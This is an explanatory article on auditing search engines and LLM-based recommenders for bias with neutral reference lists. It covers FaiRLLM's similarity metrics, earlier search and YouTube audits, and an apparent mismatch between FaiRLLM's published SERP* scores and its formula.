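# Auditing recommender and search systems for bias with a neutral reference list, and the limits of the method

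## What is a neutral reference list, and what is it meant to reveal?

A neutral reference list, or neutral list, is the set of results that a search engine or recommender system returns when the request says nothing explicit about who is asking. Researchers who test such systems for bias often collect this list first, then repeat the request with a label added, such as "woman", "Muslim" or "aged 70", and measure how much the results change. The list is called neutral because of how the request is worded. The results themselves may still favour some people, and much of the dispute over the method is about whether they do.

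A recommender system picks a few items out of many for a user: films on a streaming service, songs, job adverts, universities. A search engine does much the same in answer to a query. The EU's Digital Services Act counts both as recommender systems. Its definition, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, covers any automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or to decide its order, including after a search. Both give the user a ranked list, and auditors usually study the first K items, called the top-K, because few people look much further. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) describe an early example of this behaviour in *Auditing Algorithms*. American Airlines found that users of its SABRE booking system tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when a better one was listed below it, and arranged the display to favour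 its own flights.

Conventional recommenders learn from records of behaviour. If people who watched the same films as you also watched a film you have not seen, the system suggests it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can make recommendations without such records. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes several roles for the model. As a generator, it writes the list itself in reply to a typed request. As a re-ranker, it orders candidates supplied from elsewhere. Because the model draws on associations in its training text, it can serve a newcomer. For the same reason, a single word in the request, such as "woman", can change the list.

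### Testing a system from outside

An audit here is closer to an experiment than to accounting. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, some under the name Emily and others under Lakisha. Only the name differs, so a consistent gap in the replies must come from the name.

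Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to internet platforms and outlined five ways to do it. The most obvious is to read the code. They doubted this would work, because companies guard their code as a trade secret, and even published code may not explain much, since a system's behaviour also depends on its data. (Expert programmers had argued in public over what a published part of Reddit's ranking code did.) The other four designs study the system from outside. A researcher can ask real users what they see, send automated queries, write programs that pose as users ("sock puppets"), or recruit people to act as testers. Sandvig and colleagues preferred recruited testers, largely because American computer-misuse law made sock puppets risky. With language models, an auditor can do something very similar to a sock puppet test with almost no effort, by typing the user's supposed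 identity into the request instead of creating a false account with a false history.

This allows audits on a scale that no housing inspector could have managed. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find that reversal in their three fields, and none of their 36 planned contrasts remained significant after statistical correction. They conclude that an audit's verdict reflects its construction more than demographic bias, which is a good reason to examine how any audit makes its comparison, including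 one that uses a neutral reference list.

Résumé studies compare names such as Emily and Lakisha with each other because a résumé has to carry some name. A request for films doesn't need one, so the list returned for a request without a name can serve as the neutral reference.

A sensitive attribute is a trait such as gender, race, age or religion. Each of its values defines a group, so "woman" and "man" are two groups under the attribute of gender. A group list is what the system returns for the same request with one group label added. Prominent audits of language models have concentrated on weightier decisions than which film to watch, such as hiring and child protection. But *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points to research that counts stereotyping in everyday interactions as a harm in its own right, even when nobody loses a job or a loan.

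### Three lists of films

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot for five films to watch on a Friday night, then asks again as a woman and again as a man. The lists below are invented.

| No label | "Woman" | "Man" |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Titanic | Inception |
| Gladiator | Notting Hill | Gladiator |
| The Matrix | Little Women | Die Hard |
| Jurassic Park | Mamma Mia! | The Matrix |
| Titanic | Jurassic Park | Jurassic Park |

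To put a number on the resemblance between two lists, auditors commonly use Jaccard similarity. It is the number of items the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 1 when the lists contain the same items and 0 when they share none. The neutral list and the woman's list share two of their eight distinct titles, *Jurassic Park* and *Titanic*, so their similarity is 2/8, or 0.25. The neutral list and the man's list share four of six distinct titles, which gives 4/6, or about 0.67. The woman's list and the man's list share only *Jurassic Park* out of nine distinct titles, which gives 1/9, or about 0.11.

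The measure falls faster than one might expect, because each replaced title both shrinks the overlap and adds to the total number of distinct titles. Two lists of twenty that have half their titles in common score 10/30, or 0.33, rather than 0.5. The measure also ignores order. A reversed list still has a similarity of 1 to the original, even though reversing the list of flights in SABRE would have changed which flight users booked.

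With three lists in hand, the auditor can make three different comparisons, and they answer different questions.

A neutral-list audit compares each group list with the neutral list to show how much the label changes the result, and whether one group's label changes it more than another's. Here, the label "man" replaces one title in five, and "woman" replaces three in five.

A direct cross-group comparison sets the groups' lists, or outcomes computed from them, against each other. It shows whether a woman and a man who make the same request get the same results. In the example, their lists have almost nothing in common, and the auditor can establish that without sending the unlabelled request. This is the older approach, used in the Emily and Lakisha studies and in the US federal "four-fifths rule" for hiring, which compares selection rates across protected groups. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*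 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the neutral-list benchmark FaiRLLM, notes that research on fairness between groups has traditionally defined it by such direct differences.

Neither comparison shows whether any of the lists is a good one. To judge that, the auditor needs a standard from outside the system, such as a census share or a user's own recorded choices. The woman who sent the request might have five favourite films on record: *Die Hard*, *The Matrix*, *Gladiator*, *Jurassic Park* and *Aliens*. The list she received as a woman would then share one title with her favourites and score 0.11. The neutral list would score 3/7, or 0.43, and the man's list 0.67. Another woman's favourites might be *Titanic*, *Notting Hill*, *Little Women*, *Mamma Mia!* and *Pride & Prejudice*. For her, the woman's list would score 0.67 and the neutral list 0.11.

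Personalization means fitting results to what a particular user wants. Stereotyped output means results that follow a generalisation about the user's group rather than what the user has said or shown. The chatbot's only information about either user was the word "woman", so both women received stereotyped output, though one of them liked it. This is why it is hard to tell the two apart from lists alone. Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, ask whether a system that recommends Italian films to an Italian speaker is personalizing or showing bias. They also worry that if women are more likely to watch romantic films and the system therefore keeps recommending such films to women, it may help produce the preference it relies on.

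### Yardstick, or the thing under test?

The neutral list, treated so far as a fixed point of comparison, can be read in two ways, and papers on the subject shift between them.

One way to read the neutral list is as the standard for judging the other lists. On this view, the user's group should not matter, and the unlabelled request shows what the system does when it isn't told the group, so any departure from the neutral list is suspect. Andre and colleagues build their measure on this idea. They define bias toward a group as 1 minus the similarity between its list and the neutral list, and write that a perfectly unbiased model would score a similarity of 1 for every attribute. By their formula, the bias in the film example is 0.33 for "man" and 0.75 for "woman". They also note, with less emphasis than the point deserves, that a model with a perfect score may not be personalizing at all.

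On the other reading, the audit tests the neutral list itself. Many people do not mention their race or religion to a chatbot, so they get the default list, which may resemble one group's list more than another's. Zhang and colleagues define fairness as the absence of prejudice or favouritism toward any group when the model makes recommendations *without* information about the group. They call the neutral results the "reference status" and use the labelled lists to find out which groups' lists the neutral one resembles. Unlike the first reading, theirs requires only that every group's list be equally similar to the neutral list, not that the similarity be 1. The problem in the film example is then that a woman who leaves her gender out gets something close to the man's list.

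The same figures can support either account. Andre and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, a catalogue of 500 highly rated films and asked it for the best twenty for various users, averaging the results over five runs. With no label, about 35.0% of the recommended films were action films. The share was 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl", but 32.0% for "a male" and 18.0% for "a female", so the choice of word mattered as well as the gender. Someone who uses the neutral list as the baseline will report that the label "girl" removes more than half of the action films, while someone who is testing the default itself will report that a user who gives no gender gets roughly what a boy or a man gets. Later research addresses how far defaults lean in general.

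Some elementary probability makes the connection clearer. Andre and colleagues suggest picturing a group list as the most likely items under P(item | group), the model's distribution over items given the label, and the neutral list as the most likely items under P(item), with no label given. If a model were perfectly consistent, the second distribution would be a weighted average of the first kind:

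P(item) = Σ P(group) × P(item | group)

where P(group) is the weight that the model's behaviour implicitly gives to each group among the people who might be asking. Say that *Titanic* has a 60% chance of appearing for a woman and a 10% chance for a man. With equal weights it appears in 35% of unlabelled lists. With weights of 80% for men and 20% for women it appears in 20% of them, and the default has moved toward the men's list although neither group list has changed. Nothing forces a language model to be consistent in this way, so the formula is a picture and not a description of the machinery. Still, it explains how a request with no label can carry an implied audience.

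The choice of reading also affects the remedy. If departure from the neutral list is the fault, the remedy is to make the model ignore the label and give everybody the neutral list. In the film example, every similarity would then rise to 1 and the audit would show no bias, but the list for the woman who loves *Notting Hill* and *Mamma Mia!* would include one of her favourites instead of four.

### Why use a reference at all?

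Auditors use neutral lists despite these complications because people outside the company usually can't check whether users get what they want. Viewing histories and ratings are private, and new users have none. A neutral-list audit needs no user data, because the auditor invents the users. Ma and colleagues recommend these audits mainly for settings where researchers have no record of preferences to check the results against. They consider audits that measure benefit to the user closer to what people care about, but such audits need a reliable estimate of that benefit.

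The auditor also does not need access to the model, because Jaccard similarity can be computed from the titles on the screen alone. Many older fairness measures require a fixed set of candidate items and the numerical scores that a conventional recommender assigns to them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a chatbot's scores are difficult to obtain, and that restricting it to a fixed set would make its recommendations worse and misrepresent how people use it.

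A single reference is also practical because it gives each group one number. An auditor with eight groups makes eight comparisons with the neutral list, whereas comparing every pair of groups would take 28.

The method's main advantage is that it needs no agreed correct answer. No authority can say which five films a person should watch, but an auditor can still measure how recommendations change from a neutral list. An auditor who uses the list as a yardstick must, however, assume that the label ought to make no difference. Ma and colleagues warn that a changed list may reflect a legitimate difference in preferences, or randomness in how a language model produces text. The assumption seems reasonable for mortgage advice but not for swimsuits, with films somewhere in between.

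## What have audits of search engines compared results with?

Auditors of search engines were choosing references long before people asked chatbots for film recommendations, and they have used several kinds. Some compared a user's results with those of an account about which the engine knew almost nothing. Others counted the men and women in the results for a query that mentioned neither, or compared the results with employment figures or with everything the engine could have shown. The meaning of "neutral", and of a departure from it, depends on which reference an audit used.

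### An account with no history

In 2009 Google began personalizing results for everyone, including people without a Google account. Two people could enter the same query and get different results, and neither could tell which ones Google had picked for them. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, an extended version of a 2013 paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) measured how often this happened.

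A query can return different results for reasons unrelated to the user. Search engines constantly update their indexes, their data centres hold slightly different copies of the index, and companies run experiments on their visitors. One search can also affect the results of the next. When Hannák and colleagues searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, Google returned the shop's Boston branch and some results for Hawaii.

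They removed most of this noise by sending identical searches at the same moment to the same data centre, and by waiting eleven minutes between queries. They then recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to run 80 searches each. Whenever one of these people searched, two automated browsers ran the same query from fresh accounts to measure the remaining noise. Any difference between the two fresh accounts had to be noise, so they counted only the extra difference in the real user's results as personalization.

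By this measure, personalization changed 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing. The experiments ran in 2012 and 2013, so the figures describe older versions of both search engines. On Google, most of the identifiable personalization came from location. For example, people who searched for a chain of shops got their local branches.

The fresh account is neutral only in that the engine has little information about its user. If another user's results differ from the fresh account's, that shows the engine treated that user differently. Hannák and colleagues did not try to establish whether the user was better off as a result, though someone looking for the nearest branch presumably was.

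They then built accounts that differed in a single trait and had each one send 120 queries a day for 30 days. For gender, they made one male account, one "other" account and two female accounts, the second of which was the control. No account left gender unstated, so the experiment compared the groups directly with each other and had no neutral reference. The two female accounts showed how much results differed through noise alone, and therefore how large a difference between the male and female accounts would have to be to count as an effect. Neither gender nor age had any effect above the noise. Only location and being logged in did. Searches from different American states had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing.

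The finding on gender cannot be assumed to hold for chatbots, because these tests specified gender in an account profile, which the search engine could ignore, and not in the request itself.

Fresh accounts are also not real users. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) used real people as their own controls. In the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, 187 participants installed a browser extension. It ran each query simultaneously in an ordinary window, with the participant's cookies, logins and history, and in an incognito window, which withholds existing cookies. The extension started from 21 queries, such as "Trump inauguration" and "Russia", and added Google's suggestions, for a total of 15,337 searches.

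They compared the two windows using rank-biased overlap, a similarity measure that gives more weight to agreement near the top of a list. They tuned it so that the first 13 positions carried 80.4% of the weight, because those positions attracted 80.4% of clicks. They defined personalization as 1 minus the overlap. It was fairly low overall, and 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google than for people who were not. Over the whole period, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how much personalization they received.

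An incognito window is an imperfect control because it runs on the same computer and connection as the normal window. Anything Google inferred from the user's location probably affected both windows, so comparing them would miss it. Each participant also had only one incognito window. A second would have shown how much results differ by chance. Without it, some of the measured personalization may be random variation.

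Robertson and colleagues measured how much each person's page differed from their own control page, then averaged the differences for each political party. Equal averages do not show that Democrats and Republicans saw the same pages. Robertson and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that later studies pair members of different parties from the same region and run their searches in parallel.

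### A query without gendered words

To find a fault in the results page that everybody gets, an auditor has to examine its content, because a control account would get the same page.

In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) tested neural ranking models, which order documents by learned associations between words as well as by exact matches, for gender bias. They took real queries from Bing's logs and asked crowd workers to pick out those that didn't refer to gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect". They ran the resulting 1,765 queries through seven ranking models on a collection of 8.8 million passages. They then searched the top results for 32 female words, including "she" and "woman", and 32 male words, including "he" and "man".

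In the simplest version of their score, a passage counts as male if it contains a male word and as female if it contains a female word, so it can count as both. The score is the share of male passages minus the share of female ones, and zero means balance. If six of the top ten passages contain a male word and four contain a female word, the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The results of all seven models leaned male. For the top ten results, BM25, an older formula based on matching words, scored 0.039, and BERT-Base, a neural model that Google released in 2018, scored 0.056. The gap between male and female passages was therefore about four percentage points with BM25 and about six with BERT-Base. BERT-Base was also much better at finding relevant passages, so engineers had good reason to prefer it. Rekabsaz and Schedl tried several versions of the score and several list lengths, and the neural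 models leaned further toward men than BM25 did in 92 of 96 comparisons.

Here "neutral" describes the wording of the query, and the results are compared with an equal presence of male and female words. A positive score shows that the results mention men more often, but not that the ranking model is responsible, because the collection may mention men more often too. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge this and point out that it does not affect comparisons between models that search the same collection. The increase from BM25 to BERT is therefore better evidence about the models than either score alone. Another reason for caution about the absolute scores is that the crowd workers saw only queries whose results already leaned strongly toward one gender.

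In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) searched for images of "person", "woman" and "man", and for an "intelligent" version of each, on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex. They collected the top 100 images for each search and concluded that the results perpetuated biases against women. Although these queries resemble the three requests for films, "woman" in an image search describes who should be in the picture, not who is searching. Results for "woman" should therefore differ from results for "person", and the relevant measure is how many women appear in the results for "person".

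An audit can also hold the query fixed and vary the documents. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) examines how retrieval models score documents that are identical except for male, female or neutral wording. For a query such as "how to become CEO", the wording should make no difference to a document's rank. For "ovarian cancer", documents about women should rank first, so the test does not apply. This design uses the same logic as the paired résumés. It also avoids the imbalance in the collection, because each document is compared with an otherwise identical version.

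### The pool the ranker chose from

Rekabsaz and Schedl based one of their measures on a method of weighting results by position from *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017). They did not adopt that paper's method of separating the bias of the ranking from the bias of the material it ranks.

Kulshrestha and colleagues studied Twitter search during the American presidential primaries. Twitter then let researchers collect public tweets as people posted them, so the team could see both the search results and the tweets they were selected from. For one week in December 2015, which included a debate for each party, they recorded the top 20 results for 25 political queries every ten minutes. Over the same week, they collected more than 8.2 million tweets that contained the query terms.

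They gave each tweet the political leaning of its author, from −1 for Republican to +1 for Democratic, which they inferred from the accounts the author followed. The input bias of a query is the average leaning of all the tweets that match it, or what a user would see on average if Twitter picked matching tweets at random. The output bias is the leaning of the ranked page, with more weight on the top. Subtraction gives the contribution of the ranking:

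ranking bias = output bias − input bias

The study calculated output bias by taking the leaning of the first result, the average of the first two, the average of the first three and so on, then averaging all of these. For example, a pool of two tweets from Democrats (scored 1) and two from Republicans (scored −1) has an input bias of 0. If the system puts both Democrats first, the running averages are 1, 1, 0.33 and 0, and the output bias is 0.58. This bias comes entirely from the order of the results, which Jaccard similarity ignores.

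Four of the queries show why the separation matters:

| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |

The search results for Sanders had the most extreme lean, but most of that Democratic lean was already in the tweets about him. The ranking changed the results for Bush far more, which an auditor who saw only the final pages would miss. People who tweeted about Bush leaned slightly Democratic, while the search page leaned clearly Republican. Popularity may account for most of this shift, and is a likelier explanation than favouritism at Twitter. When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the same tweets by number of retweets alone, the ranking bias for Bush was −0.46.

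In this design, "neutral" means a random draw from the pool, and any difference from that draw shows what the ranker added. The pool itself may not be balanced. A random sample of Twitter users had an average leaning of 0.25 toward the Democrats, and a search system with no ranking bias would still pass such a leaning on to its users. The political labels are also imperfect. When the method could assign a label to an ordinary user, it matched the user's declared politics about 86% of the time, and an author's party is a poor guide to whether a tweet helps or hurts a candidate. The Republican tweets in the search results for Clinton included one that called her a murderer.

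The design also depends on seeing the pool of candidates, which outsiders rarely can. A chatbot that writes film titles from memory has no such pool to collect.

### Figures from outside the engine

An auditor who is worried about the pool itself can't use it as the standard. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) used a standard from outside the engine, comparing image results with the real workforce. The study covered 45 occupations, according to Langston's (2015) account for the University of Washington. Women made up 11% of the people in the top 100 Google images for "CEO", compared with 27% of actual American CEOs. The image searches date from July 2013 (University of Washington, 2015). On average across all the occupations, women were slightly under-represented. Kay and colleagues also found that the images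 exaggerated stereotypes.

The Pew Research Center (2018) applied the same idea to 105 occupations and more than 10,000 images, using software instead of people to estimate the gender of each person shown.

This kind of reference can reveal a fault that comparing users would miss. If every account in the country gets a page of CEOs on which 11% are women, the accounts will all match one another and any control account.

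Employment figures are a good test for distortion, but they do not establish what a search engine ought to show, so it is harder to say whether 27% is the right target. A page that matches the workforce accurately shows an unequal profession, and some people would prefer to see equal numbers even though that would be inaccurate. Kay and colleagues found that people rated results more highly when they fitted the stereotype of the job, but also that changing the share of women in the images could change people's beliefs about the real share.

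In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched for images of a "person" in 37 countries and compared the gender balance of the first 100 results with each country's score on an index of gender inequality. Results were more biased in countries with more inequality. Because the index doesn't give a correct gender balance for any country's results, this comparison can show that bias and inequality vary together, but not that a particular page of results is wrong. They also found that seeing such results led people to think and act in ways that reinforced inequality, which they suggested might in turn perpetuate the bias.

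Even a simple count of men and women in pictures depends on many small decisions. *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024) reports many checks on such decisions. Its findings held after controls for repeated images, the position of images in the results, whether people were drawn or photographed, and how often Americans search for each category.

No official statistic exists for political slant, so auditors have had to build one. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) scored websites by the relative shares of registered Democrats and Republicans who had posted links to them on Twitter. A site scores as neutral if Democrats and Republicans shared it at similar rates. The score describes the site's audience, which may not match the slant of its articles.

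### Scoring a page for misinformation

Audits of conspiracy theories on YouTube combine an outside judgement with a weight for position, and the score they use later found its way into audits of language models. People watch each video and label it 1 if it promotes a conspiracy theory, −1 if it debunks one and 0 if it does neither. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, then calculated the search-page misinformation score, which they took from an earlier audit by Hussein and colleagues:

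score = Σ x_r × (n − r + 1) / [n(n + 1) / 2]

Here n is the number of results, r is a video's position and x_r is its label. On a page of ten results, the first video has a weight of 10 and the last a weight of 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the score between −1 and 1. Suppose a page has three videos that promote, ignore and debunk a theory, in that order. The score is (3 + 0 − 1)/6, or 0.33. If the order is reversed, the score is −0.33.

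A score of 0 can mean that promotion and debunking cancel out, or that nothing on the page is relevant. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of election misinformation, also scored videos as 0 if they were in other languages or had disappeared from YouTube.

In March 2021, Tomlein and colleagues had automated accounts watch 40 videos that promoted one of five conspiracy theories, then 40 that debunked it. They set each account's gender to "rather not say". Each account searched YouTube before watching anything, and the researchers called those results the neutral baseline. They ran every scenario ten times because, in a trial, only about 70% of the videos recommended to identical accounts were the same.

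Search results hardly changed. The average score for searches about vaccines was −0.60 at the start, −0.63 after the promoting videos and −0.68 after the debunking ones. Recommendations, which Tomlein and colleagues scored with a plain average that ignores position, changed more. For theories about the 9/11 attacks, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.42 after the promoting videos and fell to 0.07 after the debunking ones.

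They also compared their results with those of Hussein and colleagues, who had run many of the same searches in 2019. The score for vaccine searches had since worsened from −0.80 to −0.63. This may have been because people had uploaded many videos about COVID-19 in the meantime, rather than because YouTube had changed its algorithm for the worse. The results for chemtrails, the theory that aircraft spread dangerous chemicals, had changed partly because Lana Del Rey had released a song with the word in its title. Comparing results from different dates mixes changes in the system with changes in the world, which is why Hannák and colleagues ran their searches simultaneously.

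With misinformation labels, an auditor can also compare groups without a neutral user. *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content* (Juneja and Mitra, 2020) ran 49 queries from each of eight new YouTube accounts, one for each combination of two genders and four age groups. Neither gender nor age significantly affected the amount of misinformation in the search results. Once accounts had a viewing history, recommendations on some topics differed between men and women, usually with more misinformation for men. In *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024), automated accounts in South Africa received significantly more COVID-19 misinformation than those in the United States under YouTube's default search order.

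Because a higher misinformation score is worse, comparing scores shows which group got the worse page, which a similarity score between two lists can't show. But two groups can have identical misinformation scores without sharing any videos.

Zhang and colleagues later adapted the score for language models. They kept the position weights but replaced the misinformation label with a check on whether each recommended title appears in the neutral list.

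## How is a language model audited against a neutral list?

The usual procedure comes from FaiRLLM, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 and tried on ChatGPT. Other researchers have since reused its requests or formulas, often with small changes, and a software library now implements the calculation. The procedure is simple, but one of the formulas does not produce the scores published under its name.

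### One word added to a request

The auditor starts with a neutral request, in which a user writes "I am a fan of" followed by the name of a singer or film director, and asks for K titles. The labelled request is identical except for a word or phrase before "fan", as in "I am a female fan of". Zhang and colleagues set K to 20.

The audit used the names of the 500 most popular singers from a list of MTV artists and 500 directors of the most popular films and television shows on the film database IMDb. A film or show counted as popular if it had more than 2,000 reviews and a rating above 7. The researchers chose famous people so that their names were likely to be in ChatGPT's training data. The audit therefore covers only users whose favourite singers or directors are famous.

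The labels cover eight sensitive attributes: age, country, continent, gender, race, religion, occupation and physique (which Zhang and colleagues call "physics"). The labels for race were "African American", "black", "white" and "yellow". An audit of race in music takes 500 neutral requests and 2,000 labelled ones, 500 for each label. The audit for directors takes the same number.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Zhang and colleagues set it to zero so that ChatGPT would choose the most probable word each time. Identical requests should then return the same list, though this is not guaranteed. The researchers compared one list per request.

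The auditor must also decide when two titles refer to the same item. Zhang and colleagues compared titles alone. When they tried requests in Chinese, ChatGPT mixed Chinese and English film titles at random, which lowered the similarity scores because a film listed under two names counted as two films. *CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and Di Noia, 2024), a later framework built on theirs, instead matches each title to a catalogue, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces and accepting near matches.

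Andre and colleagues object to naming an artist in the prompt. Somebody who asks for songs as a fan of Taylor Swift will probably get Taylor Swift songs, whatever else they say about themselves, so the label is less able to change the list. Their own audit gives the model a catalogue and a label but no favourite artist. When they added to the prompt that the user was a fan of action films, Gemma 3 12B's lists for many labels became more similar to the neutral list. A high similarity score in FaiRLLM may therefore be due as much to the singer's name as to the label having little effect.

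### What a low similarity is supposed to mean

Zhang and colleagues test the neutral list itself, because their definition of fairness concerns favouritism "when generating recommendations without using such sensitive information". If the neutral list looks more like the list for white fans than the list for black fans, the model's default recommendations lean toward white fans. They therefore describe the group whose list is most similar to the neutral list as the most advantaged, and the group whose list is least similar as the most disadvantaged.

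This last step also assumes that each group's list is roughly what its members want. A black fan who doesn't mention his race gets a different list from the "black" one. That hurts him if the "black" list would have suited him better, but helps him if that list was a stereotype. Deldjoo and Di Noia raise a related objection, that a changed list may be good personalization, and add a check against users' recorded preferences.

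### Three ways to compare two lists

FaiRLLM measures similarity in three ways. In the formulas below, R is the neutral list and Rₐ is the list for group a. The rank of title v is r(v) in the neutral list and rₐ(v) in the group list. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each formula gives the score for one request, and the audit averages the scores over all M requests, such as the 500 singers, to get one number for each group, Sim(a).

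The first measure, Jaccard@K, is the familiar Jaccard similarity of R and Rₐ, which ignores order.

The second, SERP*, is the adapted misinformation score from the YouTube audits:

SERP*@K = Σ 1[v ∈ R] × (K − rₐ(v) + 1) / [K(K + 1)/2], summed over every v in Rₐ

SERP* gives a shared title K points at the top of the group's list and 1 point at the bottom. The sum is divided by the total number of points available, so identical lists should score 1. The score doesn't depend on where a shared title stood in the neutral list, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, swapping two shared titles in the group's list leaves it unchanged.

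PRAG*, the third measure, looks at pairs of titles. It checks whether the title that comes first in the group's list also comes first in the neutral list:

PRAG*@K = Σ 1[v₁ ∈ R] × 1[r(v₁) < r(v₂)] × 1[rₐ(v₁) < rₐ(v₂)] / [K(K − 1)/2], summed over all pairs v₁ ≠ v₂ in Rₐ

A title missing from the neutral list has an infinite rank there. A shared title therefore counts as correctly placed if it comes above an unshared one, while a pair of unshared titles adds nothing to the score. Of the three measures, only PRAG* penalises a change of order among shared titles. If the group's list is the neutral list in reverse order, Jaccard and SERP* are both 1 and PRAG* is 0.

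In the earlier example, the neutral list of films was *Inception*, *Gladiator*, *The Matrix*, *Jurassic Park* and *Titanic*. The woman's list was *Titanic*, *Notting Hill*, *Little Women*, *Mamma Mia!* and *Jurassic Park*, and the man's was *Inception*, *Gladiator*, *Die Hard*, *The Matrix* and *Jurassic Park*. The Jaccard similarity to the neutral list was 2/8 for the woman's list and 4/6 for the man's.

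SERP* assigns 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the five positions, for a total of 15. The woman's list has shared titles in first and last place, so it scores 5 + 1 = 6 points, and 6/15 is 0.40. The man's list has shared titles in every place except third, so it scores 12 points, or 0.80.

PRAG* scores each list on the ten pairs that its five titles make. In the woman's list, *Titanic* ranks above three films that are absent from the neutral list, and those three pairs count. Its pair with *Jurassic Park* does not count, because the neutral list ranks *Jurassic Park* higher. The other six pairs don't count either, because the higher-ranked film in each is absent from the neutral list, so the list scores 3/10. In the man's list, every pair counts except the two in which *Die Hard* is the higher-ranked film, so the list scores 8/10.

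Zhang and colleagues summarise the group averages with two numbers. The sensitive-to-neutral similarity range, or SNSR, is the gap between the highest and the lowest:

SNSR@K = max Sim(a) − min Sim(a)

The sensitive-to-neutral similarity variance, or SNSV, is really a standard deviation, as the square root shows:

SNSV@K = √[ Σ (Sim(a) − mean)² / |A| ]

The sum runs over the groups, |A| is the number of groups, and "mean" is the average of their similarities. A higher value of either number indicates less fairness.

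| | "Woman" | "Man" | SNSR | SNSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| SERP* | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| PRAG* | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With two groups, SNSV is always half of SNSR, so it adds no information. With more groups, SNSR depends only on the two extremes, while SNSV also reflects the groups between them. Adding another label to an attribute can raise SNSR but never lower it, so an attribute with many labels, such as country, tends to look more biased than one with two. Neither number shows which group's results are furthest from the neutral list, so the reader also needs the group averages.

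SERP* and PRAG* also depend on which list the auditor treats as the reference. If the woman's list and the neutral list swap places in the formulas, so that hers becomes the reference, SERP* falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and PRAG* from 0.30 to zero. This does not matter as long as every group's list is compared with the neutral list in the same direction. But when an auditor compares a woman's list with a man's, there is no reason to choose either one as the reference. For that comparison, Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, adapts both measures by calculating them in both directions and keeping the lower score.

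That adaptation is part of LangFair, a free Python library from the American company CVS Health. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) explain in *LangFair* that the library can compare recommendations either between two groups or across a whole attribute, as FaiRLLM does. An example in its documentation, CVS Health's *Recommendation Metrics*, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The example uses lists of ten songs for two singers. One group's lists each share nine songs with the neutral list, and the other group's share eight. SNSR is 0.15 by Jaccard and 0.016 by SERP*. By PRAG* it is exactly zero, because differences in song order happen to cancel out the difference in overlap, so an auditor who reported only PRAG* would call the results perfectly fair.

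### The SERP* scores do not fit the formula

That 0.016 is smaller than it should be, and so are the SERP* scores in the original paper. In Zhang and colleagues' results for music, physique has both the highest Jaccard similarity, 0.80, and the highest SERP* score, 0.25, a combination the printed formula cannot produce.

Two lists of 20 titles that share s of them have a Jaccard similarity of s/(40 − s). A similarity of 0.80 therefore means about 18 shared titles, since 18/22 is 0.82. The points for 20 positions add up to 210. If the two titles that differ are at the top of the group's list, the list loses 20 + 19 = 39 points and scores 171/210, or 0.81. If they are at the bottom, it loses 3 points and scores 0.99. The formula therefore gives a score between 0.81 and 0.99, and the published score is less than a third of that.

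Averaging over singers doesn't explain the gap. If the lists were identical for four singers in five and completely different for the fifth, the average would be 0.80 on both measures.

Dividing by four would nearly explain the scale of the published scores. However, they go up to 0.2546, slightly above the 0.25 maximum that this would allow.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues' *FaiRLLM* code repository uses a notebook called process.ipynb for the calculation. CVS Health's LangFair, which has its own implementation of the FaiRLLM measures, provides a clue to the constant. Its example includes the results and all the songs, so anyone can redo the calculation by hand.

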